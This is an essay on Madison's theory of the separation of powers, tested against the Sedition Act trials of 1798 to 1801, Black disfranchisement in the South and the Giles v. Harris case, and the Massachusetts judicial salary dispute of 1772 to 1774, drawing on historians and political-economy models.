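Madison expected the branches to restrain one another because each would defend its own powers. In July 1798, ten years after *The Federalist 51*, Congress outlawed some kinds of criticism of the federal government. The president signed the law, and federal judges helped convict people under it. No branch was taking power from another, so none had the motive to resist that Madison had relied on. By the time the law expired in March 1801, voters had turned out the party that passed it.

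### How three branches enforced one law

By 1798 the supporters of Presidents Washington and Adams called themselves Federalists, and their opponents, who had gathered around Vice President Thomas Jefferson, called themselves Republicans. Madison, who had been a Federalist in the older sense of supporting the Constitution, was now a Republican. France was threatening American ships that carried British goods, and Adams asked Congress for a much larger army and navy and for new taxes to pay for them. Many Federalists feared that French sympathisers would subvert the country from within. According to Ragsdale's *The Sedition Act Trials* (2005), Congress responded by raising the residence requirement for citizenship from five years to fourteen and letting the president expel any noncitizen he judged dangerous. Many immigrants supported the Republicans, so the longer wait for citizenship also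 kept likely opponents from voting. The Sedition Act followed, passing the House by 44 votes to 41, and Adams signed it on 14 July.

The Act punished conspiracies to oppose federal authority and false statements intended to defame the government or stir up sedition. In some ways it was milder than the English common law it came from. Under common law, prosecutors only had to show that a publication tended to incite opposition. The Act also required them to show falsehood and malicious intent, and it let the jury decide whether the law covered the statement. Early drafts had set drastic penalties even for general criticism, so the need to win a close vote may have moderated the bill. But the Act protected only one side. It covered the government, Congress and the president, according to the teaching site EDSITEment, so defaming Vice President Jefferson was not a crime under it.

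Federalists had a serious argument for the Act, which was that voters who believe lies about their officials will misjudge them. Justice William Paterson of the Supreme Court told a grand jury that seditious libel was a crime against the people who had elected those officials. But under the Act, the officials whom voters were judging, or people those officials had appointed, mostly decided which statements were false. Adams told his secretary of state, Timothy Pickering, that the writings of Thomas Cooper, a Pennsylvania editor, deserved prosecution. Pickering had a federal attorney search a Richmond newspaper for passages to prosecute. Marshals, whom the president appointed, summoned the jurors, and several defendants accused the marshals of picking Federalists. Supreme Court justices, who then travelled the country to preside over trials, urged juries to convict.

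Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont, was campaigning for re-election when a grand jury indicted him in October 1798. He had written that under Adams he saw "every consideration of public welfare swallowed up in a continual grasp for power". He wrote this before the Act passed, but it appeared in print afterwards. Lyon told the court that the Act was unconstitutional. He also tried to prove his remarks about the president's pomp by asking Paterson, the presiding judge, who had dined with Adams, whether he had noticed any there. Paterson said he had not. According to the trial report, *Lyon's Case*, the jury could not consider whether the law was constitutional, only whether Lyon had published the words and meant to bring the president and the government into contempt. The jury convicted him within an hour, and Paterson sentenced him to four months in prison and a fine of $1,000.

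Lyon's constituents re-elected him while he was in jail, by a landslide, according to Middle Tennessee State University. Federalists in the House then tried to expel him but fell short of the required two-thirds vote, a rule that was one of the few auxiliary precautions that helped him.

At his trial in April 1800, Cooper said that citizens could not vote rationally without complete freedom to discuss public officials. Justice Samuel Chase told the jury, as a reason to convict, that Cooper had tried to rouse the people against Adams "so as to influence their minds against him on the next election". The truth defence was of little use. Most of the statements in the indictments were opinions, and Chase required defendants to prove every part of the charge, which for the writer James Callender covered twenty passages. According to Ragsdale, no defendant won an acquittal by proving the truth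 of what he had written. No judge let a jury consider whether the Act was constitutional, and no court ruled on the question.

Historians disagree about how many people the government prosecuted. Ragsdale puts the number at 26 or more, including a New Jersey man who drunkenly jeered at Adams. A shorter summary from the Federal Judicial Center gives fifteen indictments and ten trials. A course text, *Ch. 4.3. Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 3*, adds 83 people whom prosecutors accused of conspiring against the government during the Fries Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. Some of the difference comes from counting speech and conspiracy cases together. All the defendants Ragsdale counts were political opponents of the administration. Nobody prosecuted Alexander Hamilton, a Federalist, when he published a long attack on Adams's character in October 1800.

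Carey (2009), in *The Separation of Powers in United States of America*, explains Montesquieu's worry that a legislature with executive power could pass a harsh law and spare its own friends when enforcing it. In 1798 Congress and the president held separate powers, but they agreed, and the result was much the same. Carey notes that Madison says little about how officials would acquire a motive to resist the other branches, and seems to assume that separate institutions would be enough. Political parties have since linked the branches, and Carey judges that party interests have usually outweighed the institutional loyalties the founders expected.

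### Madison's reply

Madison had also expected the state governments to restrain the national one. After leaving Congress in 1797, he wrote the Virginia Resolutions against the Alien and Sedition Acts, and the state's legislature adopted them in December 1798. The resolutions asked the other states to join in declaring the acts unconstitutional, and called the right to examine public officials and discuss them freely "the only effectual guardian of every other right". Kentucky had passed similar resolutions, which Jefferson had drafted in secret, but no other state joined them. Several northern legislatures replied that judging federal laws was the role of the federal courts, which were then convicting Republican writers.

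Madison answered these legislatures in a long report, known as the Report of 1800, that Virginia's House of Delegates adopted in January of that year. Federalists claimed that freedom of the press meant only freedom from censorship before publication, as in English law. Madison replied that the English rule came from a country where Parliament was sovereign and people feared the Crown. In America the people were sovereign and had limited the legislature as well as the executive. The press therefore needed protection from both, and punishment after publication could silence it as effectively as a censor. Letting defendants prove the truth of what they wrote did not protect them enough, since political writing mixes facts with inferences and opinions that nobody can prove in court. Some officials also deserve contempt, and a law against bringing officials into contempt punishes the writers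 who expose them.

He then wrote that the right to elect the government is the essence of a free and responsible government, and that the value of that right depends on what voters know about the candidates' merits and faults. The Act protected incumbents from criticism but not their challengers. In the 1800 election, it would protect the president but not the vice president, who was running against him.

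In *The Federalist 51* Madison took dependence on the people as given and asked what to add to it. By 1800 he was arguing that officials could weaken that dependence by passing an ordinary law, even with every auxiliary precaution still in place. The precautions would then lose much of their value too, because a senator who no longer fears the voters has less reason to oppose a president on their behalf. Madison had also changed his view of appeals to the public, or at least had found an occasion great enough to justify one. In No. 49 he had feared that such appeals would stir up passion, but now he was writing for state legislatures and newspaper readers in the year before a presidential election.

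### How much the election of 1800 proves

The Act did not silence the opposition. Republican newspapers multiplied while it was in force, and Callender went on writing editorials for Jefferson from the Richmond jail. In the election Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, won 73 electoral votes each to Adams's 65, and the Republicans also won the next House. Because Jefferson and Burr had tied, the outgoing House had to choose between them, with each state casting one vote. It took thirty-six ballots. On the last one, Vermont's Federalist congressman did not vote, so Lyon, the state's other congressman, cast its vote for Jefferson.

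The Act expired on 3 March 1801, the day before Jefferson took office. He pardoned people convicted under it. In 1804 he told Abigail Adams, the former president's wife, that he had discharged everyone being punished or prosecuted under the Act.

The voters checked the Federalists when no branch of government had, but not immediately. Fear of France was strong in 1798, and the Federalists gained seats in the congressional elections after the Act passed. Lyon's victory that winter was an exception. By 1800 voters had many other reasons to oppose Adams, including the new taxes, the enlarged army and his quarrel with Hamilton. No one knows how many votes the Sedition Act changed.

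The result was also close. New York's twelve electors all voted for Jefferson, and if they had voted for Adams, he would have won by 77 to 61. The electorate was also far from the whole people. Almost all voters were white men, most states required them to own property or pay taxes, and in most states the legislature chose the presidential electors. The Constitution gave southern states additional electors for the enslaved people they held, who could not vote. Historians commonly credit Jefferson with at least a dozen such electors, more than his margin of victory. These additional electors may therefore have decided the election that ended the Sedition Act.

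Another difficulty is that the Act was set to expire in 1801, so it would have lapsed even if Adams had won, unless Congress renewed it. But the Federalists had chosen a date at the end of Adams's term, plausibly because they didn't want to leave such a law to a Republican president. If so, dependence on the people moderated their behavior before anyone voted, because they might lose the election.

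The election came too late for some of the people the Act had harmed. Lyon had finished his four-month prison sentence by February 1799, and Cooper had finished his six-month sentence by October 1800. The election also changed who held office more than it changed officials' principles. When Federalist newspapers attacked Jefferson in turn, he suggested that a few selected prosecutions in the state courts would do the press good.

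The Act's ineffectiveness probably helped the voters most. The government had to try defendants one at a time, in a country with many printers and no national police. Madison argued that punishing criticism disables elections, and a government better able to punish it would have been a stronger test of his argument. A government that owned the newspapers, or could close them all in a week, might have won in 1800 under the same constitution.

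### When divided powers help voters

Economists have studied when a division of powers helps voters. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini 1997) starts with a problem Barro had studied, in which officials can enrich themselves and voters can only threaten to dismiss them. It then divides the government into an executive and a legislature. Whether voters gain depends on what each body can do without the other, which is easiest to see with invented numbers.

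In the example from Barro's model, voters had to let an official who could seize 10 at once take 2 a term. He values income in each term at 0.8 of the same income one term earlier, so a steady income is worth five times its per-term amount to him today, and 2 a term is worth the same 10 he could seize.

Now give two officials separate access to the same treasury, so that either can spend from it without the other's consent. Suppose that voters let each take r a term. Staying in office is then worth 5r to each. An official who empties the treasury gets 10 less the r that his colleague has taken. To prevent this, the voters need

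5r ≥ 10 − r,

so r must be at least 10/6, or about 1.67. Between them the two officials take about 3.33 a term, where one official took 2. The voters are worse off for having divided the government, because they must now give two people a reason not to empty the same treasury. Economists call this a common pool problem. In an earlier version of the work, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), Persson and colleagues warn that separation can harm voters in this way.

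Voters do better when the two bodies must both agree to a policy and want different things from it. Suppose the executive alone decides how much money to collect beyond the cost of public services, up to 10, while the legislature alone decides who receives this surplus. A selfish legislature will keep all of it. The executive then gains nothing by collecting a surplus and risks defeat for raising taxes. If its office is worth even slightly more than private life, it will collect only what the services cost, and the legislature will have nothing to take. The executive is the weaker body here, since it has no say in dividing the money, and that weakness puts it on the voters' side. (The example assumes that the legislature cannot raid the money meant for services. If it could, voters would have to leave it something.)

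Persson and colleagues argue that separation of powers, with the right checks and balances, also makes it easier for voters to get information out of officials. In Ferejohn's model, voters could not tell a lazy official in a good year from a diligent one in a bad year. A second body that had its own access to the facts and something to gain from exposing the official could tell voters which kind they had.

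All this fails if the two bodies collude. The legislature could promise the executive half of the surplus, and they would then collect 10 and take 5 each. The voters would in effect face a single official again, and would have to let the pair take 2 a term to keep them from taking everything. If the two bodies deal only once, the executive has little reason to trust the promise, because the legislature divides the money last and could keep it all. The promise is more believable if they expect to deal with each other for years, or if one can remove the other. In parliamentary systems the legislature usually can remove the executive, so Persson and colleagues say the rules for appointing governments need careful design to prevent collusion.

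Their companion paper, *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), compares the two systems in another model, not with data from actual countries. In that model, the parliamentary system has more waste and higher taxes, and it redistributes money towards a majority, but it comes closer to providing enough public goods. Branches that cooperate easily can do useful things as well as harmful ones.

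Officials can also collude to control what the public sees. Carolan's paper on constitutional theory, *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?*, gives the example of the European Union's institutions, which negotiate over legislation in closed meetings. They are rivals, but they all benefit from settling their disputes out of public view.

The Federalists of 1798 went further than the officials in these models. Persson and colleagues let the two bodies compete or collude over money while voters keep the power to dismiss them. With the Sedition Act, the president and a majority in Congress tried to weaken that power by making themselves less likely to lose office for misconduct. Rivals compete over money because one loses whatever the other takes, but officials can all enjoy protection from criticism at once. The two elected branches therefore had nothing to quarrel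 over and no promise to enforce. The judges did not face election, but that independence gave them no reason to resist the Act, and many of them seem to have believed in it.

### Which control does the main work

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that Madison had two goals he could not reconcile. Madison accepted that citizens should have an equal right to set the general direction of government, but he also wanted to guarantee the liberties of minorities whose advantages of status, power and wealth he thought an unrestrained majority would not tolerate indefinitely. On this reading, the constitutional checks exist to hold back the majority. Dahl also doubted that the checks were what prevented tyranny. He thought that competing groups restrain the government anyway in a society that has many of them, and that the formal checks would probably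 fail in a society without them.

Carey (1978), in *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model*, replies that Dahl and other critics have confused the danger of a majority oppressing a minority with the danger of a government ruling everyone arbitrarily. Carey argues that Madison separated the branches to prevent arbitrary rule. When Madison turns to oppressive majorities, near the end of No. 51, he relies on the variety of groups in a large republic and gives the branches no part in the solution. In Carey's view, Madison wanted to prevent governmental tyranny while keeping popular control of government, and did not intend the separation of powers to frustrate the voters.

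Carey's reading of Nos. 47 to 51 is the stronger one, although Hamilton did name blocking bad laws as a secondary use of the president's veto. But if Carey is right about what the branches were for, the Sedition Act counts more heavily against them, because officials were punishing their critics, which is the kind of arbitrary government that Carey says the separation of powers should prevent. Printers, an opposition party and the voters of western Vermont resisted more effectively than any branch did, much as Dahl would have predicted. Yet Dahl's competing groups also depend on some formal rules. The Act's opponents needed an election to change the government, and it took place on time because the Constitution fixed the length of Adams's term.

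On a third reading, Madison was less attached to any particular arrangement of branches. *Madisonian Separation of Powers* (Ferejohn, 2003) treats the division of powers in the *Federalist* essays as a provisional attempt that Madison expected Americans to adjust with experience, so long as the adjustments respected popular sovereignty. Madison's conduct between 1798 and 1800 fits this reading well. When the branches failed to stop the Sedition Act, he defended the conditions under which people could vote the government out, rather than proposing a better veto or a new council.

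Carolan goes further and argues that the branches get their power to resist one another from popular support. A constitution can give a senate or a court the right to block an action, but others will obey only if enough of the public thinks the institution is entitled to block it. He finds the idea in *The Federalist*, which warns that the Senate will be unable to keep even its constitutional authority against the House unless it wins a share of the people's affection. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, Aziz Huq's review of Josh Chafetz's book on Congress, describes a similar theory. Chafetz holds that formal rules settle little about how much power each branch has, and that the branches win or lose authority by making their case to the public.

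Carolan's main modern example is Hungary. The government lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed 274 of them, and created a new office that could fill the vacancies. The European Commission sued Hungary for age discrimination and won, but the government kept its new judges. In a poll from 2009, the year before Viktor Orbán's party won power, 77 percent of Hungarians said they were dissatisfied with how democracy was working. Carolan suggests that institutions with so little public support were in a poor position to defend themselves. The poll supports him only loosely, because it measured dissatisfaction with democracy in general, not with judges.

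The aftermath of the sedition trials is some evidence for his view. The judges had used their full legal authority, and many Republicans came to see them as Federalist partisans. Once in power, the Republicans repealed a recent expansion of the federal courts, and in 1804 the House impeached Chase, partly for his conduct at Callender's trial. The Senate acquitted him, but according to Ragsdale his impeachment ended the sweeping jury instructions that had occasionally brought politics into the courts in the late 1790s.

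If a branch can resist only when the public supports it, as Carolan argues, it will be weakest against a popular government that is mistreating an unpopular minority. The judges in Weeden's case faced that situation in Rhode Island. Carolan doesn't think public support is sufficient. He wants institutions to have independence, and authority that rests on legal rules as well as public acceptance.

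The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are more willing to do without the legal rules. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that the separation of powers has collapsed in the United States, because Madison was wrong to expect that officials' ambitions would make them defend their institutions. But they write that as legal constraints on the executive have weakened, "the bonds of politics have tightened their grip". A president needs public support to govern, and they argue that this now constrains him more than the courts or Congress do.

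The Sedition Act gives Posner and Vermeule a good deal of support. The courts did not stop Adams, and a majority in Congress helped him, but he lost the next election. Carolan accepts that the law misses much of how modern government works, but raises three objections. First, Posner and Vermeule write about the executive, so they do not offer a replacement for the whole system of checks. Second, their evidence that politics subjects a president to some scrutiny does not show that he will govern impartially, given the known biases of elections. Third, they neglect what a formal separation of powers contributes to the rule of law, for instance by forcing a government that wants to single out a group to state its purpose to other institutions.

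The events of 1798 suggest a further objection, that political constraint needs legal protection. A president restrained mainly by public opinion has a strong reason to control what the public hears, and he may also try to change who can vote. The Federalists did both. The immigrants Adams could now expel had no vote to use against him, and Congress had just made new arrivals wait nine more years to become citizens. Adams expelled nobody under the new law, but these immigrants had to rely on his restraint and the goodwill of voters.

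## Black Southerners after disfranchisement, governed by officials who did not need their votes

Between 1890 and 1908 eight southern states rewrote or amended their constitutions to stop Black men from voting. These states still held elections, and the legislative, executive and judicial branches remained separate in both the state and federal governments. Disfranchisement took away Black men's share in what Madison called the primary control on government, dependence on the people, but left auxiliary precautions such as the separation of powers in place.

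People enslaved in 1788 were already in this position under Madison's own design, since no federal official needed their votes, even indirectly. The three-fifths rule even counted them toward extra House seats for the states that enslaved them. Slaveholders depended on their labour, but being needed gives people control only if they can withhold what others need, and the law of slavery existed to prevent that. The Constitution itself required states to return anyone who had escaped from slavery in another state. Madison's remedy for unjust majorities, the variety of groups in a large republic, did not help either, because a minority benefits from it by joining coalitions, and enslaved people had no votes to bring to one.

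### How the states took the vote

After the Civil War, Congress required the defeated states to let Black men vote before rejoining the Union, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. Pildes recounts in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000) that Black turnout was near 90 percent in many of the elections that followed, and that about 2,000 Black men held public office. Two-thirds of adult Black men still voted in the presidential election of 1880, three years after the federal army withdrew.

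White Democrats had by then regained power through fraud, gerrymandering and violence. The worst single day was at Colfax, Louisiana, where attackers killed at least 105 Black people who were surrendering. But Black votes kept some value. The Democrats' opponents won between a third and a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s (Naidu 2012, *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*). Even Democrats who manipulated Black votes often had to give something to the Black political brokers who could deliver them.

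The new rules avoided mentioning race. The poll tax was no more than two dollars, but a voter often had to pay it six to nine months before the election, and in some states he also owed the tax for every earlier year he had lived there. A literacy test generally required him to read a section of the state or national constitution. Until 1903, Alabama's 1901 constitution offered an easier way to register. A man could register for life if he had fought in one of several wars, was descended from someone who had, or was of "good character" and understood the duties of citizenship. The president of the convention that wrote this constitution said openly that the aim was white supremacy, within the limits of the federal Constitution.

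The men behind these constitutions were mostly wealthy, landowning Democrats who also wanted to be rid of Republicans, Populists and the poorer white voters who might support them. In Mississippi the number of registered white voters fell from 118,890 to 68,127, and nearly all Black voters lost the vote.

| State | Black voters before | Black voters after |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 189,884 registered on the eve of the 1890 convention | 8,615 registered in 1892 |
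| Louisiana | 130,334 registered in 1896 | 5,320 registered in 1900 and 730 in 1910 |
| Alabama | About 181,000 eligible in 1900 | About 3,000 registered in 1903 |

Some of the earlier figures are too high. Louisiana's rolls in 1897 listed more white voters than the state had white men, probably because padded rolls made it harder to spot stuffed ballot boxes. The later figures are less doubtful. In Virginia and North Carolina, estimated Black turnout in the 1904 presidential election was zero.

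### Giles v. Harris

Jackson Giles, the janitor of the federal courthouse in Montgomery, Alabama, had voted in the city from 1871 to 1901. When the registrars refused to enrol him under the new constitution, he sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 other Black residents of the county. Booker T. Washington, the most influential Black leader of the time, publicly advised Black southerners to give up political agitation, but he secretly chose and paid Giles's lawyer.

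In 1903 the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to order Giles's registration. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two reasons in the opinion, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. Giles claimed that the whole registration scheme was a fraud on the federal Constitution, and Holmes asked how a court could then join in the fraud by adding another name to the list. His second, practical reason was that if the white population of Alabama was determined to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them", and the Court was not prepared to have its officers supervise elections. Holmes concluded that relief from a great political wrong would have to come from the people of the state or from the political branches of government.

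In a passage in Election Law Blog's *Foner at The Nation*, the historian Eric Foner objects that the case was precisely about who counted as the people of Alabama. Holmes was telling Giles to seek help from an electorate that Alabama had just removed him from. Justice David Brewer, dissenting, thought the case was fairly simple. Giles said that he was entitled to vote for a congressman and that officials had wrongly stopped him, and in Brewer's view he kept his rights even though officials had done the same to many others.

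Giles sued again, this time for damages, a remedy Holmes had seemed to leave open. Alabama's supreme court held that if the registration rules were void, the registrars had no authority to enrol him and owed him nothing for refusing, and that if the rules were valid, the registrars were immune. The US Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1904.

A month later a U.S. House committee considered a challenge to the election of a South Carolina congressman. The losing candidate said that the state's new constitution had unlawfully disfranchised thousands of Black voters. The committee replied that a legislature was "not the ideal body" to judge such a question, and that any citizen who had lost his vote could take a lawsuit to the Supreme Court, which had already told Black voters to turn to Congress.

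Under Madison's theory, ambitious legislators should guard the House's right to judge its own elections, and for thirty years they did. Between 1869 and 1900 the House set aside the results of more than 30 southern elections because of fraud, violence or intimidation against Black voters. In the last two decades of the century it seated 26 southern Republicans or Populists who had lost because of fraud. A Republican majority therefore gained seats, or at least denied them to the Democrats, by protecting Black voters.

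But the Republican Party came to care more about northern economic issues and foreign policy. Democrats blocked an 1890 bill for federal supervision of elections and in 1894 repealed the Enforcement Acts, which had let federal agents police elections, and the Republicans accepted this. The House seems to have defended its power for about as long as Black votes were useful to its majority.

Holmes may have been right that a court order would have achieved nothing, and the legal historian Michael Klarman thinks a win for Giles would probably have changed little for Black southerners. Pildes is less sure, because white southerners were more divided than Holmes assumed. Alabama's constitution passed its referendum by 26,879 votes, but only because twelve plantation counties that reported late favoured it by 30,753. The other 54 counties together voted against it. In some of the twelve, the votes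 in favour came to three times the number of eligible white men, so either many Black men voted to disfranchise themselves or officials invented votes. A ruling for Giles might have helped opponents of disfranchisement in Alabama, or in North Carolina, where the change won only 58.6 percent of the vote even though violence and intimidation had kept almost all Black voters away.

### Schools, land and the freedom to leave

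Naidu tried to measure what Black southerners lost along with the vote. In the model behind the study, politicians choose taxes and public services to maximise

white welfare + Φ × Black welfare.

Φ is 1 if Black and white citizens can vote equally easily, and it falls towards 0 as voting becomes harder for Black citizens. With Φ at 0.1, a politician will take a dollar from white landowners for Black schools only if spending it is worth at least ten dollars to Black residents. The politicians in the model would do this even without prejudice, because they seek votes and, as in the deterrence formula, mistreating people who cannot vote does not raise their risk of losing office.

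The study compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state line between 1870 and 1920, when the two states often had different voting laws. These neighbours tend to have similar land, weather and racial attitudes, so if they start to differ when one state passes a law, the law is a likely cause. Each poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the kind of election. Presidential turnout dropped by about a quarter right after the laws passed, and it had not been falling relative to the neighbouring counties before then. This is evidence against the political scientist V. O. Key's view that the laws largely confirmed an exclusion that had already happened.

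Each law also cut the number of teachers per Black child by 10 to 23 percent, depending on how Naidu measures it, while the number per white child did not change significantly. The value of farmland per acre rose by about 3.5 percent, and the Black population fell by about 4 percent. From the changes in land value and population, Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent.

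The results on land and migration are shakier than those on turnout and schools. When Naidu uses all southern counties instead of the border pairs, the effect on land values is about half as large, and the Black share of the population no longer falls. The schooling result also weakens when the comparison accounts for other voting laws, such as the secret ballot, but this is a smaller problem because a printed ballot that voters had to read for themselves also kept illiterate men from voting. Segregation laws are a more serious problem. If states passed them at about the same time as the voting restrictions, a comparison across state lines can't fully separate their effects from those of losing the vote.

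Black schools survived partly because Black workers could leave. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that threatening Black families' meagre schooling would drive the best of them out of the state and cause "a complication of the labor problem". The economist Robert Margo found that Black families did move in search of better schools, and that this induced local governments to provide some. Officials who did not need Black votes still had some need for Black labour, because the landowners they served needed it. The ability to leave gave Black Southerners less influence over officials than the vote would have, and southern states reduced that influence further by restricting workers' freedom to move.

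Black southerners also gained little when other people got the vote. Public school spending rose after the Nineteenth Amendment enfranchised women in 1920, and Carruthers and Wanamaker (2015), in *Municipal Housekeeping*, attribute up to a third of the increase between 1920 and 1940 to the amendment. But most Black southerners, women included, still could not vote, and Carruthers and Wanamaker find that white schools gained far more than Black ones, so women's suffrage widened the racial gap in school spending. The new voters evidently cared about schools, but their concern did much less for the children of people who could not vote.

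The southern states are an imperfect test of what rivalry among officials can do, because disfranchisement left them with one dominant party. Black southerners lost their votes and, with them, the politicians who might have competed for their support. The national government is better evidence, since its parties and branches were still rivals. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress when the Court decided Giles's case, and they had no reason to help southern Democrats. But they were also pursuing northern investment in the South and did not want a fight over Black rights to interfere with it. When no official depends on a group of people, rivalry among officials helps that group only if one of the rivals happens to want something that benefits it. Humans might be in the same position among rival AI systems.

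### Help from people who could vote

Black Southerners regained the vote with a great deal of help from officials who had not needed their votes. A group can therefore win protection without having direct power over the officials who provide it.

The Supreme Court acted well before Congress did. In much of the South, the Democratic primary effectively decided the election, and the party admitted only white voters. In 1927, Holmes himself wrote the opinion that struck down a Texas law barring Black voters from primaries. The party eventually adopted the ban as its own rule, and the Court unanimously allowed it in 1935. The Court overruled that decision by eight votes to one in Smith v. Allwright nine years later.

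Klarman (2001), in *The White Primary Rulings*, reports that 3 percent of eligible Black southerners were registered to vote in 1940 and 20 percent by 1952. He attributes a significant part of the rise to the decision.

Klarman explains the Court's change of mind mostly by politics. President Franklin Roosevelt had replaced nearly all the justices. The country was fighting the Nazis with Black soldiers in its army, and Klarman thinks the justices must have noticed the contradiction, though he admits this is speculation. Northern congressmen overwhelmingly supported abolishing the poll tax, which suggests that their voters disliked the white primary too. Southern Democrats blocked legislation to abolish the poll tax in the Senate, but they could not stop the Court in the same way.

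The decision still needed people to enforce it. Lower courts had ruled against the white primaries of Virginia and Florida in the early 1930s, but Black registration there barely rose. By 1944 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had many more southern branches that could bring lawsuits, and officials who obstructed Black voters faced a greater threat of prosecution by the Justice Department. Thousands of Black veterans went to city halls with their discharge papers, which exempted them from the poll tax, and demanded to register. The number of registered Black voters in Georgia grew from roughly 20,000 in 1940 to 125,000 in 1947. The ruling had much less effect in the rural South.

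Black southerners could also disrupt the system that excluded them. Klarman argues that Brown v. Board of Education, the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation, helped them indirectly by hardening white resistance. In his account, that resistance led to violent confrontations, and the violence led Congress to pass civil rights laws. In March 1965 state troopers beat marchers at Selma, Alabama, and the following week President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights bill.

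Marchers who refuse to go home are withholding obedience, so this protection still rested partly on a kind of dependence on the people. But in the 1870s, violence against Black southerners had not been enough to win them protection. Federal prosecutors won convictions after the Colfax massacre, but the Supreme Court overturned them. By 1965, many more voters elsewhere objected to the violence they saw, and Congress and the president needed their votes. Some of those voters were Black people who had moved north, where they could vote.

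People cannot dismiss protectors of this sort, which is the weakness Madison saw in a king who shields a minority. Republicans in Congress defended Black voters for a generation and then stopped, and Black southerners could do little about it. The Voting Rights Act passed in 1965, sixty-two years after Giles's defeat.

The Act did roughly what Holmes had said a remedy would require. Federal officials went into southern counties and took over voter registration. In Alabama, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 19 percent to 52 percent by 1967. That same year, the Black registration rate passed 50 percent in every southern state, according to NBER's 2012 research summary *Valuing the Vote*.

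State money followed the new voters. In the research itself, Cascio and Washington (2012), also titled *Valuing the Vote*, use the fact that the Act ended literacy tests in seven of the eleven southern states, while the other four had none to end. The published version of *Valuing the Vote* covers twenty years and makes the comparison in three steps:

- It measures how state aid to each county changed after the Act.
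- It compares that change in counties with many Black residents and counties with few.
- It checks whether the gap between them grew more in the states that had lost a literacy test than in those that never had one.

The last step removes the effect of anything that favoured heavily Black counties across the whole South. Turnout and state aid both rose more in the heavily Black counties of the former literacy-test states. A 10 percent rise in turnout went with a roughly 10 percent rise in aid. The aid went to counties, where local officials might still have spent most of it on white residents, so the study is better evidence of whose support state politicians had begun to seek than of who benefited.

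## Judges, who were freed from election and protected in their pay

Disfranchised Black southerners suffered under officials who did not need their votes. Supreme Court justices do not need anyone's votes either, yet they opened the southern primaries to Black voters two decades before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. The framers deliberately made federal judges independent of voters. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, so he needed a reason to exempt one branch from it almost entirely.

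### Madison's exception

Madison gives two reasons in No. 51 for exempting judges from popular election. Judges need unusual qualifications, so he thinks the best way to choose them is whichever method finds those qualifications most reliably. Permanent tenure also soon ends their dependence on whoever appointed them.

Permanent tenure makes it fairly safe to let the president and Senate choose the judges, because it leaves the president little control over them afterward. An official has reason to please the president who appointed him if the president can remove him or refuse to reappoint him. A judge appointed for life faces neither threat, and the president has little left to offer him except promotion to a higher court. A judge elected for life would likewise soon stop depending on the voters. Whether it is safe to have judges who depend on nobody is a separate question, and Madison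 takes their tenure as given in No. 51.

### The Massachusetts salary dispute, 1772 to 1774

Before independence, Americans had argued over who should pay the judges of Massachusetts. The colony's legislature, the General Court, had always voted the salaries of the governor and the judges, usually a year at a time. In 1767 Parliament imposed the Townshend duties on colonial trade, partly to create a fund from which the Crown could pay such officials directly. Ministers put the plan into effect one colony and one office at a time, according to the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Boston Opposes Independent Salaries for the Judges*.

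In the summer of 1772 a committee of the Massachusetts House asked Governor Thomas Hutchinson whether the king now paid him, and he said yes. The sum was £1,500 a year, according to a Boston protest reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *A List of Infringements and Violations of Rights* (2013). The House resolved that the change broke the colony's charter, and that Hutchinson was no longer the sort of governor the people had agreed to accept. In a letter he drafted but did not send, printed in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Selected Correspondence*, Hutchinson wrote that between thirty and forty members had opposed the first resolution. When the House decided to print how each member voted, only 19 would oppose the whole set. Hutchinson was not neutral, but if he was right, dependence on the voters kept some members from voting according to their own views.

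The protest was fairly mild at first, since it made some sense for the king to pay his own servant. It grew that autumn, when Boston learned that the Crown would also pay the five judges of the Superior Court, with £400 for the chief justice and £200 for each of the others. The Boston town meeting asked Hutchinson to call the General Court to discuss the salaries. When he refused, the town founded a committee of correspondence to rouse the rest of the province, and other towns soon set up their own.

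The judges had some reason to welcome the new Crown salaries. The General Court paid them poorly, and the Colonial Society of Massachusetts notes that the assembly had at times withheld payment because it disliked the court's decisions. The colonists were therefore defending an arrangement in which judges already depended on the assembly for their pay, and they objected to the Crown taking over that role. Josiah Quincy, a Boston lawyer quoted by the historian Nina Sankovitch, said everyone knew who appointed and dismissed the judges, then asked, "But who pays them?" A protest in *The Writings of Samuel Adams, Volume II* complains that Crown salaries would make the judges "intirely independent of the people" and "absolutely dependent on the Crown" for both their appointment and their support.

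In one sense the colonists still paid the salaries, through duties on their trade. The Boston protest called this the step that would "complete our slavery", because Parliament had imposed the tax without their consent. Paying the salaries had given the colonists influence over officials only while their assembly could withhold the money.

William Brattle, a militia general, defended the new salaries at the Cambridge town meeting in December 1772. He said he supposed the judges would receive them during good behaviour, making them "independent both upon the king and the people". John Adams answered him in seven newspaper essays, which appear with an editors' note in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *On the Independence of the Judges*. Adams argued that the act of Parliament gave the Crown no power to grant a judge a salary for life. He also rejected Brattle's claim that the common law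 protected a judge's office. English judges had traditionally served at the king's pleasure, and they gained secure tenure only through an act of Parliament in 1701. Adams pointed to Sir John Holt, England's chief justice, who believed that his commission had ended with the death of William III in 1702 and that he needed a new one from Queen Anne.

If Brattle had been right about the terms, the judges would have had much the same independence that the Constitution later gave federal judges. But they served at pleasure, so the new salaries left them dependent on the Crown "for Bread as well as office", as Adams put it in his recollections, *Independence of the Judges*.

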